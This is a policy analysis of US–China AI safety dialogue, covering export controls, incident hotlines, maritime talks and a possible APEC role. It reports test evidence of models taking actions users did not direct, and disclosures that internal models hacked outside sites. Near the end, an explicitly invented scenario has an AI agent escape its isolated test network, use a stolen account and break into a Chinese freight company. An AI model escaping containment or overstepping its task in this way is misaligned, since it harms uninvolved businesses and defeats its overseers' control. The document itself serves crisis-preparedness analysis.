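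Both taskforces made similar requests: a channel agreed in advance that would run from technical staff up to trade officials, clear responsibility with a human involved, and cooperation on standards. They cited the International Maritime Organization, the UN body that sets safety rules for shipping, as a precedent for the standards. Their channel would connect many economies and deal with commercial disruption, while the bilateral line that Trump and Xi agreed on a month later concerns serious incidents involving the two countries' own models.

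The results reached APEC's officials within days, through PECC's written contribution to an APEC policy dialogue on the digital economy and AI on 25 August. PECC's executive director, Kaewkamol Pitakdumrongkit, then briefed the senior officials in a plenary chaired by Chen Xu. According to the text of her briefing (PECC, 2026), she said that a lack of established channels had delayed the response and that participants differed widely in their ability to detect an incident.

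She also reported that a panel held after the exercise had warned of growing evidence from tests that some advanced models attempt actions their users did not explicitly direct. The panel saw this as a reason to treat "AI safety, governance and risk management as present-day priorities". Luo and Miailhe's public article describes the same discussion but uses "secure and reliable AI development" in place of the briefing's "AI safety". Their phrase is much closer to APEC's own wording. They add that managing risk is a condition for growth, not an obstacle to it.

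American and Chinese officials at the plenary therefore heard a speaker in an APEC meeting room talk plainly about AI malfunction. Track 2 exists to allow such statements from people who cannot commit any government. But three months later the leaders adopted a technology statement that did not mention incidents, and the Outlook's sections on trade, connectivity and innovation provide no channel for reporting them. PECC has offered to repeat the exercise. Viet Nam, which hosts APEC in 2027, can decide whether to hold it alongside the officials' meetings.

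## What happens to technical dialogue when one side restricts the other's access to technology?

An American rule limiting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres came into force on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. China had protested against the rule two days earlier, but the meeting went ahead. This is weak evidence that dialogue can survive such restrictions, because Xi was the host and cancelling would have embarrassed him. But the two governments have been restricting each other's access to technology while holding talks since 2022, so there are several episodes to compare.

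### What Washington restricts

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has required licences for exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and of machines for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, which also have leading makers of such machines, added their own limits in 2023. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales even of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, but it allowed them again that summer.

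Nvidia's H200 is the best chip China may now buy. The US Commerce Department used to presume that it would refuse export licences for the H200. Its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, now decides each application on its merits under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. The policy's upper limit is 21,000 points of "total processing performance", a score based on how many calculations a chip makes per second and how precise they are. The H200 scores about 15,800.

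The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American customers' orders and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the product's American sales. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. An independent laboratory must confirm each shipment's performance before it leaves the United States. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no controlling owner in China. This rule prevents the kind of arrangement APEC has for telecoms, in which one economy accepts testing by another's laboratories.

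Few of these chips have reached China. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved exports of 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to a congressional report described in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China.

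Bessent says China has placed few orders because it wants to build up its own chipmakers, Reuters reported. That may be right, although the two American companies presumably expected customers when they applied to sell more than 3.4 million chips. Chinese firms could also get computing power by renting chips newer than the H200 in other countries.

### Renting chips abroad

The November rule is meant to close that route. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the threshold is 12 million points of processing performance, roughly 760 H200s, and that the department adds together data centres that are linked to share work. The rule also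 applies if an operator takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies operating there. The first four are APEC members, so a dispute between two members now restricts four others. Those four have their own reason to want the restrictions discussed, but they have no seat in the talks between Washington and Beijing.

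The rule's timing appears to have more to do with American politics than with the summit. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. The company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had left amid allegations of an affair with an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that uses advanced chips to supply computing power to Chinese firms. The administration also expected hard questions from Congress. Bessent said the presidents did not discuss the allegations in Shenzhen.

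The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who leads the AI talks with China, had said in May that he knew nothing about the Commerce Department's chip licences. Six months later he was accusing the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, of failing to keep Nvidia chips from China, and the Treasury had helped draft a rule to address that failure.

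### What Beijing restricts

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90 per cent of them. Since April 2025 its exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in the strong magnets in electric cars and missiles. In October 2025 China extended the controls to five more metals, processing technology and some battery materials. It also claimed authority over foreign products containing Chinese rare earths, as Washington has long done with products made using American chip technology. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the April licences were never part of the truce and remain in force.

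After the Busan meeting, China paused the October measures for a year. On 9 November 2026 it extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), published the same day, set the same end date for Washington's pause on its plan to apply its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by firms already on it.

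In December 2024, Beijing responded within a day to new American chip rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use, to the United States. It suspended the ban in November 2025 and later extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items* (2026). A separate ban on selling goods with military uses to the American armed forces stayed in place throughout.

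| Control | Imposed by | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips and chipmaking tools | United States | In force; case-by-case licences for the H200 and weaker chips |
| Chinese use of advanced chips in overseas data centres | United States | In force since 19 November |
| Companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms | United States | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Seven rare earths | China | In force; licence needed for each sale |
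| Five more rare earths, related technology and some foreign products | China | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony for American buyers | China | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
| Dual-use goods for the American military | China | In force |

The matching dates show that the two governments already bargain over export controls in the trade talks led by Bessent and He.

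### Channels that grew out of the controls

Export controls can also give a country a reason to admit a rival's officials. In April 2004, at a meeting of their Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, the United States and China exchanged letters setting out how American officials could visit Chinese companies that had bought controlled goods. On these "end-use visits", American officials, accompanied by officials from China's commerce ministry, check that the goods are where the buyer said they would be and that nobody has passed them to the military. The visits are among the most intrusive technical contacts the two countries have agreed on, and China accepted them because its companies wanted the goods.

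In 2006 the same commission set up a working group on high technology and strategic trade. Chinese officials used it mainly to ask the US to loosen its export controls, while American officials wanted proof that China would enforce the controls it already had. The group didn't resolve that disagreement. The commission last met in November 2016, and the Trump administration then replaced it with a new economic dialogue that met once.

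In the years before 2022, American officials complained that the Chinese ministry was delaying the visits. On 7 October 2022, the day of the first big chip controls, the Commerce Department announced that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, the company concerned would go on a list that makes buying American goods harder. After another 60 days, the company could go on the blacklist. Visits soon picked up. The department took about 25 Chinese companies off the first list that December and 27 more in August 2023, after completing checks on them. China's commerce ministry welcomed the second removal.

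This is the best evidence that restriction and technical contact can go together. It suggests that Beijing had a reason to cooperate because Chinese companies that let inspectors in could go on buying. A company that cannot get a licence at all has no reason to let them in. The H200 policy preserves some of that incentive in principle, since buyers have to disclose their remote users, but the incentive weakens if Chinese companies don't buy the chips.

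When Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo visited Beijing in August 2023, she and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, set up an exchange of information on enforcing export controls. Officials held the first meeting the next day. Washington presented the exchange as a way to reduce misunderstanding of its security policies, and Raimondo said she was not negotiating over them. Seven weeks later, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again. An American official said at the time that Washington had warned Beijing to expect the update.

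The US warning about its export controls spared China a surprise without limiting what the United States could do, much like the notices of military manoeuvres that the Cold War blocs gave each other. But the information exchange gave Beijing little reason to preserve it if relations soured, since Chinese officials could mostly read the rules for themselves. A working group on commercial disputes, created during the same visit as the exchange, met twice in 2024. After Trump returned to office, the controls became part of the trade talks, where both sides could bargain over them.

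### The chip industry's own council

The World Semiconductor Council brings together the chip industry associations of mainland China, Taiwan, the United States, the European Union, Japan and South Korea. It grew out of a 1996 agreement that followed a decade of trade disputes between the United States and Japan. The Chinese association joined in 2006. Taiwan takes part as Chinese Taipei, as it does in APEC. Officials consider the industry's recommendations at a yearly Governments/Authorities Meeting on Semiconductors, whose name, like APEC's "member economies", avoids calling every participant a state.

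The council works on tariffs, customs rules, counterfeit chips, government subsidies and the certification of products that use encryption. Its best technical result concerns perfluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that chip factories use for etching and cleaning. In 1999 its members at the time promised to cut their emissions to 10 per cent below an agreed baseline by 2010, and they cut them by about 32 per cent. After China joined, the council set a new goal, measured in emissions per square centimetre of silicon, and its members shared advice on equipping new factories. The council published combined figures, so no company had to reveal its own.

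The council issued joint statements in 2023 and 2024, after Washington had cut Chinese companies off from the best chips. Industry rivals could evidently still meet under the controls, but this evidence covers only two years and does not include the rare earth disputes of 2025 or the latest rule. The council has no say over export controls, much as the Economic Commission for Europe had none over COCOM's embargo list. Its members can share ways of reducing pollution because cleaner factories don't give rivals better chips. A method for making an AI model more reliable might well make it more useful too, so it would be harder to share.

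### What actually stopped talks

The clearest break in US–China dialogue in recent years came over Taiwan. Three days after Nancy Pelosi landed there in August 2022, China announced eight measures. It cancelled three sets of military meetings and suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants, none of which concerned Taiwan. The measures did not include the economic talks.

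The first big chip controls came in October 2022, two months after Pelosi's visit, and did far more damage to China's economy. Beijing did not respond with another round of cancellations, which suggests that technology restrictions were not what had driven it from the table. Biden and Xi met on the sidelines of the G20 in Bali on 14 November and agreed to resume climate talks. The gap was shorter the next year. Washington widened the chip controls on 17 October 2023, and four weeks later the two presidents met at Woodside, where they restored military talks and promised new talks on AI.

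Dialogue broke off again in July 2024, when China refused to hold a second round of nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The first round, in November 2023, had been the two governments' first such talks in nearly five years. China may have lost little by refusing, since American officials had already complained that it gave no substantive reply to their proposals. Four months later in Lima, Xi still joined Biden in the statement on human control over nuclear weapons, although the specialists who might have worked out its meaning were not meeting.

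When China objected to American technology restrictions, it usually responded with restrictions of its own, such as the ban on gallium and germanium exports. Its rare earth licences of April 2025 followed steep American tariffs. In October 2025, after China announced wider rare earth controls, Trump threatened to call off his meeting with Xi in South Korea, writing that he saw no reason to hold it. They met anyway three weeks later and suspended the measures that had caused the dispute.

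The one real exception began in September 2018, when Washington sanctioned a Chinese military procurement department and its head, Li Shangfu, for buying Russian fighter aircraft and missiles. The sanctions barred the department from receiving American export licences. China called its navy chief home from a visit to the United States and postponed talks between military staffs. By 2023 Li was defence minister, and with the sanctions still in place he refused to meet his American counterpart in Singapore. The two countries' defence ministers did not speak again until April 2024, after Li had lost his post. Restrictions can therefore stop talks, at least when they target the people who would hold them.

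These episodes are few, and governments don't always give their real reasons. Beijing may also suspend the talks Washington values most, which would explain why it chose military contacts and climate in 2022 but not trade. On either reading, an AI working group run by diplomats or defence officials would be at risk of suspension in the next crisis over Taiwan. One run by Bessent and He would probably be safer from that, though more exposed to a collapse of the tariff truce.

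There is much less evidence of what officials exchanged once they met. In Geneva in 2024, China spent part of the only round of AI talks protesting against American controls. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (Brookings, 2026), MacCarthy and Schonander blame a mismatch between the delegations, since the Americans sent technology officials and the Chinese sent political ones. The mismatch probably made matters worse, but a Chinese delegation of engineers would still have had instructions from Beijing, where the controls were the main complaint.

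### China's complaint about containment

China argues that the United States uses security as a pretext for holding it back. The day after the Commerce Department announced the November rule, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun accused the United States of overstretching national security and "unjustifiably suppressing" China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus the two presidents had reached and threatened countermeasures, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry had made a similar protest in October, when Washington ordered civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. It said China kept AI "safe, controllable, and reliable", according to Xinhua's *China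 firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

Beijing's suspicion extends to proposals for AI safety. In September, when the heads of American AI companies were calling for slower development, China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fear-mongering". The United States has stronger models and far more computing power, so an agreed slowdown would probably freeze its lead, as would limits on the largest training runs. A Chinese official could believe that losing control of AI is a serious danger and still see these proposals as an attempt to keep China behind.

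Some American arguments make the suspicion reasonable. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants tighter controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, as well as safety agreements that "would likely place some constraints on China's development of AI" and modest ones on American models. Morrison Foerster describes the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power needed for frontier models, for both civilian and military use.

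But the complaint does not fit every proposal. A hotline for reporting accidents would not reduce China's computing power, and neither would an agreement to keep people in control of weapons. Xi has repeatedly called for human control of AI. The controls also began a year before Washington and Beijing promised AI talks, so Washington did not need the talks to justify them. Beijing has the most reason to be suspicious of proposals that would limit how capable its models can become.

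### The American fear of a trade

Many people in Washington worry that China will offer talks on AI safety and expect chips in return. They can point to earlier cases in which the United States eased technology restrictions on China. In 2018 Trump eased a ban that threatened to put ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, out of business, after Xi raised the matter with him. In May 2025 the United States restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the limits in July as part of a deal for rare earths. That December, Trump announced that he had told Xi he would let Nvidia sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

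The closest precedent for an AI safety dialogue is US–China cooperation on narcotics. In 2020 Washington blacklisted a forensic science institute of China's police ministry over abuses in Xinjiang, and Beijing cited this as a reason for not cooperating against fentanyl. The United States removed the institute from the list in November 2023, right after the Woodside meeting, and a joint working group on narcotics met in Beijing two months later. American officials defended the exchange as worthwhile. Critics could fairly reply that it taught Beijing to withhold technical cooperation until Washington lifted a restriction.

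There is no public evidence that China has asked for chips in exchange for talking about AI safety. It has protested the export controls but kept talking. If Chinese companies really are ordering few H200s, offering that chip would gain the US little in negotiations, although access to better chips through overseas rental may gain it more.

MacCarthy and Schonander want export controls kept out of AI safety talks and handled in a separate channel. They reject any bargain between the two, including one that would give China better chips in return for limits on the open models its companies publish. They also warn against Washington using safety talks to limit what Chinese models can do. McGuire agrees that export controls belong in a separate channel, and thinks tighter controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. But his proposal for constraining Chinese development would bring the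 aim of the controls back into the talks.

The scheme is attractive because neither government would have to give anything up. Each would tell the other what it does about a shared danger, and would continue doing so whatever the other decided. This removes the occasion for a bargain over chips, but it also removes a government's main reason to give its rival information it would rather withhold.

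### Can the two be kept apart?

After returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and would hold while the two countries raced for the lead. He also said that American companies needed to stay ahead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using. In making the second remark, he used a safety concern to justify keeping the lead, which is what Beijing suspects Washington of doing. He was more careful in his speech of 10 November, when he acknowledged that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*.

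The arrangements for the dialogue do little to separate AI from trade and technology restrictions. Before the September talks in New York, people familiar with the plans said the agenda would cover AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues, and would stay flexible (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Bessent also wanted to discuss both downloadable and closed models. The Treasury, which leads the dialogue for Washington, has since written a new restriction.

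Events after 16 November support him more than the organisation chart does. China protested sharply, but Xi met Trump three days after the announcement. On 24 November Beijing extended its suspension of the metals ban. In Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), a researcher at a Chinese commerce ministry institute called this a sign of "continued goodwill and flexibility". By early December China had not announced the countermeasures it had threatened. According to BigGo Finance, the presidents also agreed to continue the trade truce, though they made no breakthrough on chips or rare earths. It may be too early to tell, since the 90 days for existing data centres had barely begun.

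Export controls can limit the safety work two countries do together even when they don't restrict meetings. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5. By July it had lifted the order for Fable, but only approved American users could use Mythos, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic had also turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access to an earlier Mythos model, which could find unknown weaknesses in software. China has an obvious interest in defending its own systems, but letting it use such a model would be politically impossible in Washington.

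The November rule repealed a general control on model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The Biden administration had introduced the control, and the Trump administration had never enforced it. The June order shows that Washington can still restrict a particular model. An American specialist could therefore explain to a Chinese counterpart how a test works, but the two might be barred from trying it together on the model they would most want to test.

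## Which AI safety matters could an economic forum carry, and which need another channel?

A government can share a safety method with a rival at little risk if the method neither strengthens the rival's systems nor exposes the government's own weak points. A standard warning label for chemicals easily meets both conditions. Much of AI safety does not, because people who study whether a model could attack a power grid have to find out how to make it do so. The conditions are harder to meet in an APEC working group than in the AI Dialogue, since officials would be speaking in front of 21 delegations.

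### What rivals can share without arming each other

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four risks of doing safety research with a rival. First, joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, because a safer model is often more useful. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model towards the answers people prefer. Second, joint work might help the weaker country catch up. Third, it might expose secrets about things other than AI, since a study of how AI could attack a country's digital infrastructure would need details of that infrastructure. Fourth, one side might abuse its access, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

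The researchers judged four areas of work against these risks and found cooperation easier on verification and protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations.

Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a company used to train it. Research on how to check such claims is unlikely to produce new AI abilities, since the developer has already made the claim. But inspectors in a data centre could learn a lot about its hardware and security, and a partner could build a flaw into the verification method so that it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the methods in public and paying people to find such flaws.

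Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release and standards for reporting accidents. Writing down what both sides already know reveals little, but governments often use standard-setting to help their own companies.

Shared infrastructure, such as computers for safety research, can also be used for other purposes, including building dangerous systems. Evaluations test what a model can do, and good testers use special prompts to draw out its full ability. The same prompts can improve the model's ordinary performance, and anyone trying to build a dangerous skill into a model can use a reliable test of that skill to measure progress.

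The 22 authors, none of whom worked at a Chinese institution, ranked the areas by their own judgement of the risks, without measuring them or estimating benefits. Verification scores well partly because it is remote from present needs, as the two governments have no agreement limiting AI whose terms could be verified. Incident standards are more urgent because the two governments already have a channel that lacks rules on which incidents to report, what information to share and with whom. The paper counts such standards as protocols, which it says would have to specify all three.

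In the early 1960s, the paper recounts, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized detonation of nuclear weapons. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. AI safety training may be harder to share this way because it is part of the model rather than a separate device like the locks.

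Scott Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would limit what the two governments discuss about AI evaluations. He thinks they could discuss how to organise red teams, groups that try to make a model misbehave before its release, but should not explain the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. This rule is workable, but it would exclude much of what makes one test better than another.

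The US and China may be closer to a shared vocabulary than the quarrel over "AI" and "super intelligence" suggests. McGlynn and Ding (2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents in their original languages and found areas of strong and moderate overlap.

### The rival plans of 2026

Several writers published plans for the AI Dialogue in 2026. Nearly all wanted regular meetings with technical experts, and voluntary exchanges before any binding commitments. They disagreed about which danger to address first and whether the talks should lead either side to hold back.

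Godek and Elmgren, researchers at the American think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), prioritize incidents. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, they propose a standing body through which the two governments would agree on definitions, routinely exchange information, set procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and review incidents afterwards. They argue that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks that are regular, narrow and useful to both.

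*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, an earlier IAPS post by Elmgren and Koh, describes how such a channel could work. It defines an AI incident as a sudden event that endangers life or property and "requires an urgent large-scale response", so a model that slowly gets worse would not count. Officials would exchange technical facts and leave blame and intelligence to others. The State Department would run the American side with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests companies' models before release. China's foreign ministry would work with its internet regulator. Elmgren and Koh expect some Americans to fear that China would demand concessions for taking part. They reply that neither government can use the channel as leverage if both see the danger as roughly equal.

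MacCarthy and Schonander, at Brookings, think even agreed "red lines" are too ambitious for now. They want experts to explain how they test for and reduce the risk that models will help with cyberattacks and weapons or make errors that could damage critical infrastructure. They cite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons as a possible model, arguing that both governments already wanted to keep humans in control and negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

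Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat and a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, asked two groups to rate twelve possible topics for their value and their chance of progress. Seven people had taken part in official US–China talks, and six worked on AI safety through Track 2 meetings. Both groups valued cooperation, but the former officials gave only nuclear risk and the use of new models to fix flaws in open-source software a better than even chance of progress. The Track 2 group was more hopeful about almost everything. Topics that rated well on both value and chance of progress included AI's help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and misuse by non-state actors. Kimmel chose all the participants from his own contacts or through referrals, so the poll is less useful for ranking proposals than for explaining why they differ, namely that people who have watched talks with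 China collapse expect less from the next round.

*The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, was the most ambitious plan. It focused on loss of control and asked the two governments to discuss slowing the development of the most advanced models. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter urging Washington to support international efforts of this kind. Two of the five results the plan proposed for September, an "AI red phone" and a date for further talks, came about in some form within weeks, but a slowdown did not. Bessent had said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

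The same plan calls on both countries to publish their research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend, on the ground that such research gives no lasting competitive advantage. Bucknall and colleagues' example of human feedback counts against this. The case for openness is stronger for containment, such as sealed test environments, because a better sealed environment does little to improve the model inside it. At a Brookings discussion in October, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment asked how to build environments that "are actually going to constrain these models", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

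Chinese scholars want many of the same exchanges but worry more about who sets the terms. The newsletter *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI, summarises their proposals from May. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University favours mutual exchange on incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk rules written by the United States alone. She has in mind moves like Bessent's promise to roll out American safeguards to the world. She also thinks a few technological powers should not govern AI as a closed club, so she has reason to value wider forums, which the American plans mostly lack.

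A commentary by China's state broadcaster, widely read as Beijing's conditions for the September talks, called for the two sides to distinguish real security threats from technological competition and for Washington to apply any rules to its own companies first, the Center for American Progress reports. Xiao sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries between the companies and universities that understand advanced models and the governments that manage crises. She wants scientists to be able to meet in third countries without fear of later losing a visa or a career over it.

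Almost every plan includes some way of reporting incidents. Five days after the Shenzhen summit, Gilad Abiri pointed out in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that an alert comes only after something has gone wrong. He thinks US–China talks should next cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

### The maritime talks as a model

Godek and Elmgren take their structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The agreement has lasted 28 years, but the meetings have not been held reliably.

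In December 2020, Chinese officers failed to dial in to a three-day video meeting with their American counterparts (The Diplomat, 2020). They attended a year later (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2021), but China then cancelled the talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the two sides did not meet again until April 2024, in Hawaii. This was the third military channel to restart since the previous November (Defense News, 2024). According to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, the officers reviewed safety-related events of the past few years, including encounters from the period when the talks were most needed but did not take place.

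The record since then is much better. Officers met in November 2024 for both a working group and the annual plenary, SCMP reported. Ships & Ports' *US, China Hold Maritime Security Talks in Hawaii* lists further meetings in April and November 2025. The April meeting took place in the month both governments tightened their export controls, so the talks continued through a severe trade dispute. In May 2026, officers in Hawaii assessed how the two sides had carried out the rules for air and sea encounters since 2025, according to CGTN (2026).

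The maritime talks are therefore a fair model for two of the four functions in the IAPS plan, routine exchange and review after the fact. They are a much weaker model for urgent notification, because the officers meet to discuss past incidents, not to manage new ones as they happen.

### Phones that nobody answered

The two governments have set up several direct links for emergencies. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists a presidential line agreed in 1998, a defence telephone link in 2008 and a cybercrime hotline in 2016. It also lists occasions when China did not answer or answered late. Jiang refused Clinton's call for several days after the Belgrade embassy bombing in 1999. After the collision near Hainan in 2001, the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador. Neither the US defence secretary nor the top US general could reach his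 counterpart during Pelosi's visit in 2022. China's defence ministry said it had refused a call about the balloon in 2023 because Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere", Fortune (2023) reported.

Freeman and McFarland offer several explanations for unanswered hotline calls. Chinese leaders suspect that hotlines encourage American risk-taking near China's coast, much as a seat belt might encourage a driver to speed. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage. Junior officials who talk to foreigners can face accusations of foreign influence, so nobody answers until the top leaders have decided what to say.

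The defence link did work in the autumn of 2020. Chinese commanders feared that Trump would start a crisis before the election, and General Mark Milley used the line to reassure them. Track 2 contacts had helped bring China's fears to the Pentagon's attention. China seems to have taken that call because it badly wanted to know what the Americans intended, whereas in 2023 it had to explain itself. If so, Beijing is more likely to answer a call about an American AI system loose in Chinese networks than one about a Chinese system loose in American networks, though this is an inference from only two calls.

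Elmgren and Koh conclude that civilian agencies should run an AI channel, since disputes disrupt military contacts first. The record only partly supports them, because two of the silences above involved civilian contacts, a president and a foreign ministry. Their stronger objection to the defence link is that a call requires 48 hours' notice, which is far too slow for software that spreads in minutes. They also want officials to use any new channel regularly for minor business, so that it is already in use when someone needs to send an urgent message.

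Another remedy is to send text instead of calling. Ruhl (2024) proposed an AI hotline in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, two years before the governments agreed on one, and Freeman and McFarland take up his later suggestion that it should carry text. A junior duty officer could confirm that a message had arrived without replying to it, which would not take courage or need a senior official's decision.

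### The ASEAN Regional Forum's list of contacts

The ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asian security body that includes both the United States and China, has worked on a similar problem with cyberattacks for a decade. Its 2015 work plan provided for a study group on preventing conflict over cyber incidents and for contact points in each government, and made all information sharing voluntary. According to the forum, China proposed a workshop in Beijing under the plan, and the United States proposed a seminar in Singapore.

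Three years later officials agreed to go ahead with exchanging contacts, in a project that Malaysia and Australia led, to prevent conflict "arising from misinterpretation of cyber incidents" (ASEAN Regional Forum, 2019). The forum's *Agenda of the 6th ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2025) shows that officials were still holding workshops on terminology, led by Cambodia and Russia, in April 2023.

The meetings have been durable. Indonesia and Russia chaired the sixth in 2024, two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *Updated Final Summary Record of 6th ARF ISM on ICTs Security* (2025) still has an item on the contact directory. The seventh meeting took place in Manila in March 2025, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Advances Regional Cyber Cooperation* (2025). The United Nations has since set up a global directory,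 which 116 countries had joined by February 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025).

Governments can easily agree on directories like these because they don't oblige anyone to answer. There appears to be no public account of American and Chinese officials using the regional directory during a real incident, so its survival shows that governments find it harmless, but not necessarily that it works. The directory also leaves out Taiwan.

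### An invented incident in Ningbo

This case is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July 2026 that internal models had hacked other organisations' sites. On a Saturday morning in California, a company is testing an unreleased AI agent on hacking exercises inside an isolated network. The agent finds a flaw in the isolation and reaches the internet. It uses a stolen account to rent servers in Singapore and, looking for more computers to finish its task, breaks into a freight-booking company in the Chinese port of Ningbo. Lorries queue at the terminal because nobody can look up the containers.

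At about two o'clock on Sunday morning in Ningbo, the freight company's night staff see a fast, skilled intrusion from foreign servers and call the police. They have no reason to think it was an accident, and a state hacking team is the obvious suspect. A few hours later, the engineers in California discover that the agent has escaped, but their records don't show what it did outside their own network.

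After an AI incident, the company involved would probably call CAISI, which it already deals with on testing but which has no evident authority to call Beijing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American bodies with a part in governing advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for model evaluation, release decisions or talks with China. The Treasury leads the AI Dialogue but does not employ the people who trace intrusions. In China, the police, the internet regulator, the industry ministry, the foreign ministry and the army may all want a say. Unless each government has already named a duty officer, officials will spend the first hours finding out whom to ask.

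The Americans can send a useful first message without revealing secrets. They could say that an AI system left its test environment at a certain time, that no government directed it, and whether engineers have cut it off. They could also list the Singapore servers and the addresses in China that the agent contacted, and promise an update within two hours. They can leave out the model's design, its scores on the hacking exercises and the testers' prompts.

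The software flaw that let the agent into the freight company is harder to handle. If the Americans describe it, the company can protect itself, but Chinese hackers could use the same flaw against American companies. If they say nothing, a copy of the agent may get back in. One compromise is to tell the software's maker at once and advise Beijing to disconnect the product until a fix is ready.

The list of addresses makes the message more credible to Beijing, although a government that had ordered the attack could send the same message. Suppose the agent had entered five Chinese companies and the police had found only one. A spy would be unlikely to reveal the other four, so a list that includes them is good evidence of an accident. It is not proof, because a government might sacrifice four small operations to hide a larger one.

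Chinese officials can then report which machines are still active so the engineers can hunt for copies. This would reveal a little about the weaknesses of Chinese companies. If the agent had reached an army supply network instead of a freight company, the officials would probably reveal nothing, and the two defence ministries would have to take over, using a telephone link that needs two days' notice.

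### What an APEC group could have prepared

The call from Washington to Beijing is a matter for the two governments, but officials from a regional body could have done much of the preparation beforehand. A wider group is useful because only Singapore's authorities can order the rented servers there to shut down, and they are not part of the bilateral channel. If the agent had used servers in Taiwan, APEC would be one of the few bodies where officials from Washington, Beijing and Taipei already had contacts.

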